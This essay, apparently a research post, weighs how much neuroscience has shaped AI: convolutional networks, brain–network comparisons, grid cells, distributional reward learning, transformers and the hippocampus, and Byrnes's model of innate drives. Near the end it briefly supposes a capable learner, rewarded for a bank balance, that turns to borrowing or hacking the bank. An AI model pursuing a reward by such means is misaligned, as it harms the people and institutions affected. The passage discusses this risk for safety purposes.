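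But this lesson was very general, and people had learned it by the 1950s, so it gives little reason to expect that another detail about the brain would be equally valuable. The disagreement is also partly about the word "neuroscience", which Hassabis and colleagues use to include psychology and the study of behaviour, so Pavlov's experiments on dogs count. Anyone deciding whether to pay for brain maps needs to know what measurements of the brain itself have contributed, and convolutional networks are the only strong case of such a contribution. None of the six cases used a detailed wiring map, but that isn't evidence against Marblestone's plan, because nobody has had such a map of a mammal's brain.

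### What citations can show

Citation counts avoid some of these arguments about who influenced whom. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analysed papers going back to 1950 and found that early AI researchers heavily cited fields as distant as philosophy and art, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. The blog post *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024) describes a chart from the study in which citations of psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and then fell until 1990. The blogger regards this as a loss, but a reader compared it to papers on aeroplanes, which probably cited ornithology less after the Wright brothers.

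Research on language models has partly reversed the trend. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found 3,962 papers on language models at leading AI venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. About a quarter (1,006) cited at least one psychology paper that wasn't also a computer science paper. Work on the neural and cognitive mechanisms of learning was one of the two groups these papers cited most.

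The ten most cited works suggest that this is not a revival of interest in the brain, because most of them are about how to test a model rather than how to build one. Four are standard statistical or survey tools, such as measures of how well two raters agree. Three are about how chimpanzees and children understand what others believe, which researchers use to design tests for language models. Only one, a 1999 review of why neural networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones, is directly about how a network learns, and its subject is artificial networks. The study also covers psychology as a whole, so it provides little evidence about neuroscience in particular.

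Citations can understate or overstate the influence of neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues say that AI researchers often use ideas from neuroscience without acknowledging them, and a citation count would miss those uses. An idea can also be cited prominently without having much effect. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the digital computer cites only one work, the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts. According to The Transmitter, the report has a chapter on whether the proposed machine is sufficiently like a brain, but the computers that followed work very differently from brains.

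### Has anything crossed over recently?

The findings behind elastic weight consolidation, the last case in the table, reached machine learning much faster than the others. In 2009 researchers reported that when mice learn a task, some of their synapses grow and stay enlarged for months, even while the mice learn other tasks. In 2015 another group used light to erase such changes, and the mice forgot what they had learned. DeepMind published the algorithm based on this work in 2017.

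After a network has learned a first task, the algorithm estimates how important each weight, *w*ᵢ, is to it. Call that importance *F*ᵢ and the weight's value at that point *w*ᵢ*. While the network learns a second task, it pays a penalty of

½ λ Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

where λ sets how strongly to protect the first task. Hassabis and colleagues compare this to attaching a spring to each weight, with stiffer springs on the important ones. With λ at 1, moving a weight of importance 10 by 0.5 costs 1.25, while the same move costs only 0.0125 for a weight of importance 0.1. The network therefore learns the second task mostly with weights that the first one hardly needed.

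A finding can reach an algorithm quickly without leading to practical success. The algorithm came two years after the 2015 experiment and eight after the first finding, but it hasn't solved forgetting. In 2026 Zador and colleagues still described forgetting as a difficulty for all current approaches to continual learning, and wrote that AI models generally stop learning once their training ends.

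More recent borrowings from neuroscience have had small effects so far. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Srikanth Ramaswamy at Newcastle University found in 2024 that artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. In 2025 the team proposed that signals like the brain's neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave, would help networks keep learning. Neither idea has had an effect comparable to that of convolutional networks. The most recent leap that the 2026 workshop paper names is the transformer, from 2017, whose link to the brain is doubtful. Its authors had good reason to include a more recent success if they knew of one, though an advance from the past year or two might not have been recognisable yet.

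### Can the past lags predict future ones?

Six cases are too few for a reliable average, and they overlap, since the first two rows lead to the same digit reader and the next three to the same Atari program. They are also mostly successes. For every Hubel and Wiesel, thousands of neuroscientists made findings that never reached AI, and the table leaves those out. We should expect a new finding picked at random to have no effect on AI, rather than an effect in 40 years.

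Long lags also hide the value of recent findings. If a finding takes 30 years to produce something useful, one from 2015 won't do so until 2045. The memo's table would then show few brain-inspired innovations after 2012 even if neuroscience were as valuable as ever. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the guidance AI does take from neuroscience often rests on decades-old findings. A long delay would explain this, but so would the simpler possibility that the early findings were the useful ones.

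Rosenblatt's successors were delayed by slow machines and little funding, but an AI company today could test a promising learning rule on a large network within weeks. This makes Byrnes's estimate of a couple of years for the final engineering more believable than it would seem from the 53 years between Hubel and Wiesel's cat experiments and AlexNet. Progress also depends on somebody recognising which details of the brain matter, and faster computers don't help with that. Fukushima had to ignore much of what Hubel and Wiesel had measured, and researchers working from a complete wiring map would have to ignore far more.

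## Does machine learning reach brain-like algorithms without help from neuroscience?

If engineers could reach the brain's algorithms without borrowing them from neuroscience, the result would still count as brain-like AGI. *M* would then be the smaller term in min(*N* + *E*, *M*), so the date would no longer depend on neuroscience or on any of these delays.

Machine learning might reach brain-like algorithms on its own, because brains and machines learn about the same world and a method that suits one may suit the other. The mathematician David Mumford conjectured in *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* (2020) that all future AI will be driven to use the algorithms that neural networks already share with mammal brains.

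But convergence can be partial. Octopuses and people separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, but their retinas are wired differently. In an octopus the light-sensitive cells face the light, while in a person the light passes through a layer of nerve fibres first.

An AI system and a brain could likewise share a learning rule, an overall architecture, or only representations, which are the patterns of activity that stand for things such as faces, words or places.

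Evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. The two-weight network described earlier could end up with the same weights after training by backpropagation or by feedback alignment, so its learning rule can't be inferred from its representations. Most published comparisons are about representations, which matter least here because brain-like AGI is about learning and decision algorithms.

### Image networks and the visual cortex

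In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed monkeys 5,760 pictures of objects and recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage in the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They gave the same pictures to an artificial network designed to recognise objects, without using the recordings to design it. For each site, they then looked for the mixture of network units that best reproduced its responses:

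predicted response = *c*₁*a*₁ + *c*₂*a*₂ + …

where each *a* is the activity of a unit and each *c* is a constant. They chose the constants using some of the pictures and tested them on the rest. The network's top layer explained 48.5% of the variation that wasn't noise, and networks that were better at recognising objects generally predicted IT better too. Later work, which *STSBench* summarises, found that early layers predict the first visual area of the cortex, V1, and later layers predict V4 and IT.

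These were convolutional networks, whose local detectors and stacked layers came from research on cats, so this isn't a clean case of convergence. A better case is DINOv3, a transformer that learned from images without labels. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with brain scans of eight people who had each looked at 10,000 scenes. Areas further from V1 tended to match deeper layers, with a modest correlation of 0.35. In magnetic recordings of four other people's brains, shallow layers matched earlier activity and deep layers matched later activity.

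Untrained networks also predict brain activity. Saxe and colleagues report that trained networks beat networks with random weights by only about 5% to 10% in most visual areas. The best image networks explained about 60% of the variation in inferior temporal cortex (IT), but much less accurate ones explained only 5% less. So part of the match between networks and brains comes from the architecture or from simple properties of the pictures, rather than from anything the network learned.

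Training accounts for some of the resemblance between artificial networks and the visual cortex. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, the same layer of an untrained network best matched both V1 and V4. With most training tasks, the trained network's best match for V4 was a higher layer than its best match for V1, as it should be if the layers correspond to stages of processing.

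Small experimental details can also reverse a comparison. Leutenegger (2026) reported in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* that backpropagation destroyed most of a network's resemblance to V1, while predictive coding preserved much of it. Three months later, Leutenegger traced the difference to a software error. With the error fixed, predictive coding did worse than backpropagation, and with other settings, backpropagation slightly improved the network's resemblance to V1.

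### Can a high score hide a different mechanism?

Under this method of comparison, a network can predict a neuron's response perfectly without containing any unit that behaves like the neuron. Suppose the neuron's response is always 2*a*₁, where *a*₁ is the activity of one unit in a network. A second network might have no such unit, only one with activity *a*₁ + *a*₂ and another with activity *a*₁ − *a*₂. Adding these two gives 2*a*₁, so both networks predict the neuron perfectly.

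*How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023) credits Niko Kriegeskorte with a stricter method that leaves out the fitted constants. Researchers measure how differently the brain responds to each pair of pictures, do the same for the network, and correlate the two lists. But Saxe and colleagues warn that a few obvious contrasts, such as living versus non-living things, may produce much of the agreement.

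In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict brain scans. One network handled V1 to V4 in a single sequence of layers, while another had a separate branch for each area. Both predicted the scans well, but only the first developed representations that built on one another from area to area. A network can therefore predict brain scans well without the hierarchy that many people had inferred from such predictions.

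Researchers can also check whether networks behave as people and animals do. Saxe and colleagues cite a study in which networks confused objects that people and monkeys easily told apart, such as dogs and guitars. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues on similar grounds, in Brain Inspired's *BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers* (2023), that predicting brain activity isn't enough to show that a network sees or thinks as people do. Martin Schrimpf, who helped create the main scoring system for such comparisons, replies in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025) that researchers would compare two human brains in basically the same way. That is fair, but two human brains already share a learning rule and an anatomy, so researchers don't have to infer those from the score.

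Schrimpf's Brain-Score ranks image networks by how well they predict monkey neurons and behaviour. If better engineering kept making networks more brain-like, their scores should have kept rising with their accuracy. When Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score in 2018, the link between the two was already weakening among networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that newer, more accurate networks had become worse at predicting IT. Abdülkadir Gökçe and Schrimpf then compared more than 600 networks and found that larger ones kept getting closer to human and monkey behaviour, while their match to neurons levelled off. This could mean that engineers' methods are drifting away from the brain's, or that they have gone beyond what the neural data can measure.

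### Language models and sentences

In 2021 Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict brain recordings from people reading sentences or listening to stories. The best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in two of the three sets of recordings. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to predict the recordings better, which suggested that the brain's language areas might be predicting words too.

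Brain scans are very noisy, so a model can explain all of the "explainable" variation while explaining little of the total variation. If noise limits even a perfect model to explaining 10% of the total, a model that explains 10% scores 100%.

Nima Hadidi, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in 2024 and 2025 and found a more serious problem. Brain scan signals drift slowly, so the responses to neighbouring sentences look alike whatever their content. The earlier study had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into fitting and testing sets, so neighbouring sentences ended up in both. A trivial predictor based only on which sentences were close together did better than a large language model. With a fairer split, sentence length and position in the passage explained an untrained model's success. A trained model did capture something about meaning, but word meanings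 taken largely out of context explained much of what it captured.

*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* also disputes the conclusion about prediction. Within a single language model, the layers that best predicted the next word weren't the ones that best matched the brain. The alternative explanation is that predicting words forces a model to discover many useful features of language, and that the brain needs those features whatever its objective. If so, the match between models and brains doesn't reveal the brain's training signal, let alone its learning rule.

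Evidence is mixed on whether larger language models match the brain better. Richard Antonello and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models predicted brain scans steadily better, up to 30 billion weights. But in 2025 Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues tracked models of eight sizes through training and found that their match to brain data rose early, as the models learned grammar, then levelled off while they kept gaining knowledge and reasoning ability. Size did not reliably predict the match once the researchers controlled for the number of features each model offered for fitting.

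### Grid cells that engineers partly put there

Grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered in rats in 2005, seemed to offer more specific evidence than a score. Each cell fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, which form a regular triangular pattern. The cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and probably help an animal keep track of where it is.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to keep track of its position from its speed and direction alone. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. An agent that used this layer could then find its way through mazes and take shortcuts. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei also reported grid-like units that year. These results seemed to suggest that any system that navigates well would develop grid cells.

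Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in 2022, after studying more than 11,000 networks. Nearly 90% learned to track position, but only about 10% of those had even one unit that might count as a grid cell. Whether grid-cell patterns appeared depended on details such as the exact shape of the signals the network learned to output. Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* quotes Schaeffer as saying that researchers had to "bake in those results" with biologically implausible choices.

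Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that the choices aren't arbitrary, because a mathematical theory predicts which signals and constraints produce grids. Even so, the case is weak evidence that machine learning reaches brain-like algorithms without help from neuroscience. DeepMind had trained its network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The engineers took place cells from neuroscience, and most networks that solved the task without the right version of them didn't develop grids.

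### A learning rule that engineers found first

The best example of convergence on a learning rule is in predicting reward. Ordinary temporal-difference learning, which turned out to describe dopamine neurons, predicts only the average reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos had a game-playing program predict the whole range of possible rewards, a method called distributional reinforcement learning. Across 57 Atari games, the program's median score was 178% of a human player's, compared with 79% for the original deep Q-network.

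A simple way to learn a range of rewards is to use several learners that adjust differently to rewards above and below their predictions. A learner's prediction rises by α⁺ times the difference when the reward is higher than predicted, and falls by α⁻ times the difference when it is lower.

| Learner | α⁺ | α⁻ | Prediction for a reward of 0 or 10, equally likely | Prediction for a reward that is always 5 | Surprise if the first option pays 6 |
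|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5 | +3.5 |
| Balanced | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | +1 |
| Optimistic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 5 | −1.5 |

The optimistic learner's prediction settles at an average of 7.5, where its rises and falls cancel. A reward of 10 raises the prediction by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75. The balanced learner alone can't distinguish the gamble from the certain reward of 5, but the three learners together can.

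If dopamine neurons worked this way, the same reward should make some of them fire more than usual and others fire less. Dabney and colleagues tested this in 2020 with recordings from mice that had received one of seven amounts of water at random. They found this split in the responses to a middling amount. The neurons that needed a larger reward to fire more than usual also tended to react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory predicts. The researchers could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received from the neurons' responses.

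Adam Lowet and colleagues added evidence in 2025 from the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. Activity there reflected both the average reward and how much the reward varied. Two classes of striatal cell mainly represented opposite ends of the range of rewards. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine inputs, the information about variability became disorganised, but the information about averages survived.

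Engineers trying to win at video games therefore extended a learning rule in a way that the brain seems to have done too. For the 2020 test, the neuroscientists used recordings that a Harvard laboratory had already made. Byrnes expects new theories to reveal things in existing data, and this is a small example. But the rule concerns how an animal learns the value of things. It doesn't explain how the cortex solves credit assignment, and the game-playing programs still used backpropagation for that.

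### Does the brain's activity look like backpropagation?

Raugel and colleagues went beyond comparing activity and looked for signs of backpropagation itself. For each picture, they calculated the error signals that backpropagation would send to every layer of DINOv3 and checked whether those signals predicted the brain recordings. If the brain sent errors backwards in the same way, the deepest layers' errors should appear first, in the highest areas, and the shallower layers' errors later, in areas closer to V1.

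The errors did predict brain activity, and in the later visual areas they explained some variation that the network's ordinary activity didn't. But the order was wrong, with areas close to V1 best matching the errors of deep layers and higher areas matching those of shallower ones. The correlation between an area's distance from V1 and the depth of its best-matching layer was −0.27. The match also peaked at the same moment for every layer. Seven other image models gave broadly similar results.

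This is the most direct evidence that a network can share the brain's representations without sharing its learning rule. It isn't decisive, because the volunteers were only looking at pictures and may have been learning very little. Their brains may also have been reducing a different error than DINOv3 does. And scanners can't detect signals in single dendrites, where Francioni and colleagues found something closer to backpropagation in mice learning a task.

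Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*. They report that optimising a layered network predicts how the inferior temporal cortex changes when monkeys learn to recognise objects. Comparing brains before and after learning is a better test than comparing them only after learning. But several learning rules can lead to the same improvement in a network, so a successful prediction doesn't show that the cortex uses backpropagation.

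### Transformers and the hippocampus

There is less evidence about architecture, and the most precise example concerns memory. In 2022, James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens showed that a transformer is mathematically close to a model of the hippocampus that neuroscientists had developed separately.

In many models of the hippocampus, the brain stores memories by Hebbian learning. Suppose each memory links a cue, *k*, to some content, *v*. Storing two of them in the same synapses gives a table of connection strengths

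*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ

and presenting a new cue, *q*, retrieves

*Wq* = (*k*₁ · *q*) *v*₁ + (*k*₂ · *q*) *v*₂.

The dot products measure how similar the new cue is to each old one. If *k*₁ is (1, 0), *k*₂ is (0, 1) and *q* is (0.9, 0.1), the network retrieves 0.9 times the first memory plus 0.1 times the second.

A transformer's attention also compares a query with stored keys and returns a mixture of the linked contents, but it exponentiates the similarities and scales the resulting shares to add up to 1. In this example the shares would be 69% and 31%, or 98% and 2% if training had made the similarities five times larger, so a transformer can retrieve one memory with less interference from the others. The calculations also show that stored synaptic strengths can perform part of the computation that attention does.

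Whittington and colleagues then trained a transformer to predict what it would sense next as it moved around, and some of its units came to resemble grid cells and place cells. The transformer also learned much better than the original hippocampal model. But the researchers had modified it to update an estimate of its position from its movements, whereas a standard language model gets information about word order from a scheme its engineers chose. The mathematics also links the transformer to one model of the hippocampus, which could be wrong.

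Attempts to extend the comparison to the cortex are looser. *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) uses the transformer as an analogy for a cortical column, which is a suggestion for theorists to test rather than a measurement. The Transmitter points out that transformers have no internal dynamics and can't tell time, whereas cortical activity keeps changing between inputs.

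### Has machine learning already found the cortex's secrets?

Millidge thinks it mostly does. In *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023), he wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". His reasons are that the models and the cortex are both very large neural networks, both learn mainly by predicting their inputs rather than from labelled answers, and AI had almost solved language and most of the senses. He argued that engineers had built an artificial cortex but not an artificial subcortex, the older parts of the brain beneath it. He thought AI could do most intellectual work without a subcortex. He saw learning from reward as a partial exception, though one that larger models might also solve.

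Millidge labelled the post as more speculative than his earlier ones. A year earlier, he had also admitted that credit assignment in the brain was a mystery. That is compatible with the post only if machine learning has worked out the brain's representations, training goal and broad architecture, but not its learning rule. He could reply that the rule doesn't matter if backpropagation does the same job.

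A commenter quoted Millidge's claim against Byrnes and added that several newer architectures, such as Mamba and RWKV, roughly match the transformer without greatly exceeding it. The commenter argued that performance may therefore be limited by data and computing power rather than by a missing algorithm. Another commenter replied that the limit could equally come from something all these systems share. That is possible, because they all learn by backpropagation from much the same text.

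Byrnes thinks an important learning algorithm remains undiscovered, and that the cortex is proof that it exists. He believes language models get most of their ability from imitating human writing, whereas people invented farming, science and companies without a more intelligent species to copy. He also points out that deaf children in Nicaragua created their own grammatical sign language, and says a language model that had never seen grammatical text wouldn't start producing it.

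A commenter pointed to a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel that makes that comparison less one-sided. Simulated agents with no language data had to cooperate on simple tasks, and they developed symbols with consistent meanings and combined them. Their language was tiny compared with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but the agents used ordinary machine learning, so part of the difference comes from what a system has to do and whom it has to communicate with.

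Byrnes has a stronger argument, which is that people need much less experience to learn. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by age 13. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about 300 billion word fragments, about 3,000 times as many. Children also see, touch and act, and evolution may have given them a head start, so the ratio exaggerates the difference between the algorithms. But two systems seem unlikely to learn in the same way when one needs so much more text.

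Byrnes was asked years ago to pick one difference between the cortex and popular artificial networks. He suggested that the cortex searches among possible explanations for one that would produce what it senses. Marblestone described a related possibility to Patel: a language model learns to predict the next word from the previous ones, but any area of the cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. For example, it could predict a sound from a sight, or the body's next reflex from either. He added that the brain might do this with something like a foundation model (the kind of large general network behind today's AI) that handles several senses. Patel asked why engineers couldn't train a network to fill in every kind of gap, and Marblestone answered, "that may be the way". If it is, the missing algorithm could be a modest change to existing methods, which machine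 learning researchers might find without help from neuroscience.

The evidence supports Millidge's view of representations, at least roughly, and reward learning is a good example for him. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that engineers have found how the cortex learns. Language models have improved a great deal since Byrnes predicted that they would fall short of AGI, which makes his prediction harder to defend. That improvement doesn't mean they have become more brain-like, because a system can become more capable while becoming less like the brain, as some image networks seem to have done.

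### The brain as a check on algorithms

Gershman proposes a more modest use for convergence. Engineers would invent their own algorithms instead of searching the brain for them, and neuroscientists would look for signs that the brain uses something similar. Such signs would be a good clue, though not proof, that an algorithm was on the right track for human-like intelligence. An algorithm could also be excellent without any counterpart in the brain. Gershman thinks the clue is most useful when several algorithms do about equally well on the usual tests.

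One of his examples is randomness. Neurons respond slightly differently each time to the same input, and researchers have suggested that this variation helps the brain explore new actions, escape from poor solutions or represent uncertainty. All these ideas came from engineering, where randomness is used for the same purposes. Distributional reinforcement learning is an even better example, because the engineers' theory made detailed predictions about dopamine that other theories did not.

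Gershman also warns against reducing the brain to one number for engineers to maximise. A network could raise its Brain-Score by exploiting quirks of the recordings, much as St-Yves and colleagues matched the scans with two quite different designs. The reliability of the check depends on the quality of the measurements, and most of the measurements needed for the cortex's learning rule don't exist yet.

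Neuroscience could still shorten *M*, the machine-learning route, if used as a check. Suppose a company has four promising learning rules, only one of which works at full scale, and each full-scale test takes six months. Testing the rules one at a time in random order, the company would take 15 months on average to find the one that works. If neuroscientists could say which of the four the brain uses, and that was the one that worked, the company would need only six months. If the company could afford to run all four tests at once, the neuroscientists' answer would save it money but no time.

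## Will cortical learning be understood before the brain's innate drives?

An AI company with the right learning rule would still have to decide what its system should find rewarding. In an animal, the steering subsystem determines what is rewarding. Byrnes expects researchers to work out how the cortex learns before they understand the brain's innate drives, and he thinks this is the dangerous order. People could then build a very capable learner without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

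### How an innate drive attaches to a learned idea

The steering subsystem runs some behaviour by itself and sends rewards and other training signals to the rest of the brain. It also does its own sensory processing. For example, the superior colliculus, in the brainstem, detects movement, faces and threats without help from the visual cortex. Byrnes argues that this duplication is necessary because, if the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will respond to a hawk, so it can't wire them to an escape reflex.

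The same problem makes human motives puzzling. People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but no innate circuit encodes the concept of a scientist. To solve this, Byrnes proposes a set of circuits he calls thought assessors, which he expects are mainly in and around the striatum. Each takes input from many learned patterns in the cortex and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem.

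Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus make an animal laugh when it detects slight danger, such as being batted or tickled, but has no other reason to think it is in trouble. Laughing signals to a playmate that the fight isn't serious. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in tickled rats, according to Marblestone's essay in Asterisk. But people also laugh at puns, which the hypothalamus can't understand.

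Suppose a baby's father usually grins before tickling. A very simple thought assessor might receive two cortical patterns, one active when the baby sees the grin (*x*₁) and one active in the nursery (*x*₂), and predict

*p* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

The innate laughter signal, *s*, is 1 during tickling and 0 otherwise. The weights could change by the same error rule that trained the single artificial unit in the first section:

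Δ*w*ᵢ = η (*s* − *p*) *x*ᵢ

Both weights start at 0, and η is 0.5. The father grins and tickles the baby in the nursery, so the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.5. Later the baby lies in the nursery with no grin and no tickling. The assessor predicts 0.5, the error is −0.5, and the nursery's weight falls to 0.25. If the two situations keep alternating, the grin's weight approaches 1 and the nursery's approaches 0. The grin can then set off laughter before any touch, although the genome didn't specify which neurons would represent the grin.

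As the child grows, the cortex learns more abstract patterns, and some of those come to predict laughter too. Byrnes proposes hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict crying, goosebumps or running away.

Some animal evidence fits this. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. So an innate system can base rewards on something the animal has learned, and can change those rewards depending on the situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This looks like a system for training many predictors separately. However, neither finding shows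 that mammals have thought assessors.

Laughter is also an easy case, because touch can be the first innate trigger. It is much less obvious what innate event could start to teach a brain guilt or compassion. Byrnes worked on that question for years before publishing a sketch of an answer in 2024.

### Why the learner might come first

Byrnes thinks the cortex is easier to understand because it repeats a similar design, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of circuits that each do something different. He also thinks nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They study how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, but rarely how the brain calculates the reward. This is his impression of the field, and he gives no count.

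He also argues that AGI needs only a small part of the steering subsystem. A learner that starts with no knowledge probably needs a curiosity drive, and AI researchers already have versions of one, which eventually helped programs beat the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It may also need an innate tendency to attend to people and language, or it might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in clouds. Existing programs that recognise human speech could supply part of that tendency. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might find a good enough set of drives within a few tries, but admits that it could be very hard.

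Byrnes leaves kindness off his list of requirements, pointing to high-functioning sociopaths, who can do mathematics, understand other people and carry out elaborate plans without much compassion. But intelligence may still require other social instincts. Byrnes acknowledges that sociopaths take an interest in people, and they presumably learned to talk with the help of whatever draws babies to faces and voices.

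A company with a capable learner could then reward it for anything. Byrnes gives the example of a system rewarded for increasing a bank balance. He expects it to work well at first, then start borrowing money or hacking the bank once it is clever enough.

But Byrnes's comparison of difficulty is somewhat lopsided. Giving a machine something like compassion doesn't require understanding every circuit in the hypothalamus, or how vomiting works. The fair comparison is between the cortical learning algorithm and the few drives behind human kindness. Byrnes has published a sketch of those drives but no worked-out cortical algorithm, though he might not publish one if he had it.

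A better argument for his order comes from machine learning. Engineers might arrive at a brain-like learner without neuroscience, but they have no similar way of stumbling on the particular drives that evolution gave humans. Suppose neuroscientists are equally likely to solve either problem first, and machine learning has a 40% chance of producing the learner before they solve either. The learner then comes first with probability

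0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

The 40% is invented, but any chance above zero tips the odds towards the learner.

### How intricate are the drive circuits?

Two mouse brain atlases from 2023, both mentioned earlier, give a sense of how many specialised parts the steering subsystem has. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) measured which genes were active in 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice and sorted the nuclei into 4,998 types, 97% of them neuronal. The midbrain, part of the brainstem, had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are also in the brainstem. Of the types the researchers could place on a map of the brain, 60% were confined to three or fewer small regions.

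Evan Macosko, one of the team's leaders, says in the Broad Institute's *Scientists map the locations of hundreds to thousands of cell types* that they "suspected the most diversity would be found in these areas" and gave them priority. Sampling a region more heavily tends to turn up more rare types, so this could have inflated the difference, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The researchers also compared regions using tissue slices spaced evenly through the brain, and a separate team reached a similar total. That team's paper, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023), reports 5,322 types in about 4 million cells, and more types of neuron in the lower part of the brain than in the upper part. An atlas of the human brain also found great variety in the midbrain and hindbrain, according to Popular Science's *New human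 brain atlas is the most detailed one we’ve seen yet*.

Chen and Macosko, who led the first of the mouse atlases, describe the difference as two scaling laws. If a region has *n* neurons, the number of cell types is roughly

*T* = *c* *n*ᵃ

where *c* and *a* are constants. They propose that *a* is well below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. Take 0.2 and 1.2 as made-up values. A learning region with ten times as many neurons would then have only 1.6 times as many types, while a steering region with ten times as many neurons would have 16 times as many. Their explanation is that each innate behaviour needs its own machinery. Swallowing, for instance, takes dozens of muscles in the right order, and the brainstem has to time it around breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway.

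In Yao and colleagues' atlas, however, the many neuron types in the lower part of the brain are more closely related to one another than the fewer types in the upper part. Some of Chen and Macosko's "bespoke" parts may therefore be variations on a common design, and a cell type defined by its gene expression doesn't necessarily have its own function. Researchers could have far fewer separate mechanisms to understand than there are cell types.

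Specialised circuits also help researchers, who can study them one at a time. Chen and Macosko list experiments on rodents in which activating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itching, nausea, a feeling of suffocation or something like the experience of social isolation. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant, drive the animal to seek company, and increase social contact when it rejoins others. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set that combines the animal's internal state with social contact to control mating.

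Scientists can already explain parts of some social drives, at least in mice, but they are much further from explaining the human ones. When doctors have electrically stimulated the hypothalamus or midbrain in patients, some have suddenly felt despair or shame, or become extremely generous. But an electrode affects many cells at once, so these cases link the regions to the feelings without showing what normally triggers them.

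Mice may also be a poor guide to human drives. Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. A 2025 study of how the hypothalamus develops, reported by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found that some genetic features are shared across mammals and others have changed only in humans. Researchers might be able to find a general learning algorithm by studying a rat's cortex, but they may have to study the drives that make people care about strangers in people, on whom most of the experiments done on mice would be unethical.

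### Do the drives also make learning efficient?

Marblestone agrees with much of Byrnes's model but gives the training signals a larger role in intelligence. He suspects that people can learn from so little experience largely because different parts of the cortex get different signals.

He cites a 2012 model of infant learning by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, in which one crude innate signal makes a series of later skills easier to learn. Hands are hard to learn to recognise from video because they are small and constantly change shape. The model gives the infant an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The cause is usually a hand, so the detector provides labelled examples of hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can find hands and faces can learn where others are looking. A child who can follow an adult's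 gaze can then learn much more from that adult.

If human learning depends on many such signals, a company with only the cortex's learning rule would have a slow learner. It would have to study the steering subsystem to improve its product, whether or not it cared about safety. Since many of the useful signals in humans concern other people, it might discover some of the social drives too. Researchers would then come to understand the learner and the drives closer together in time than Byrnes expects.

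Byrnes accepts a weaker version of this. His minimal list includes curiosity, attention to people and language, and perhaps signals that help organise the learning subsystem during development. He and Marblestone disagree mainly about how long the list is.

Even a long list of innate drives might not include kindness. A signal that draws a baby's attention to faces would help a machine learn about people whether it later helped or exploited them. Engineers could also invent their own training signals or use more data, as they have with language models. Marblestone's hypothesis makes it more likely that companies will study the drives, but it gives them little reason to study the ones behind compassion.

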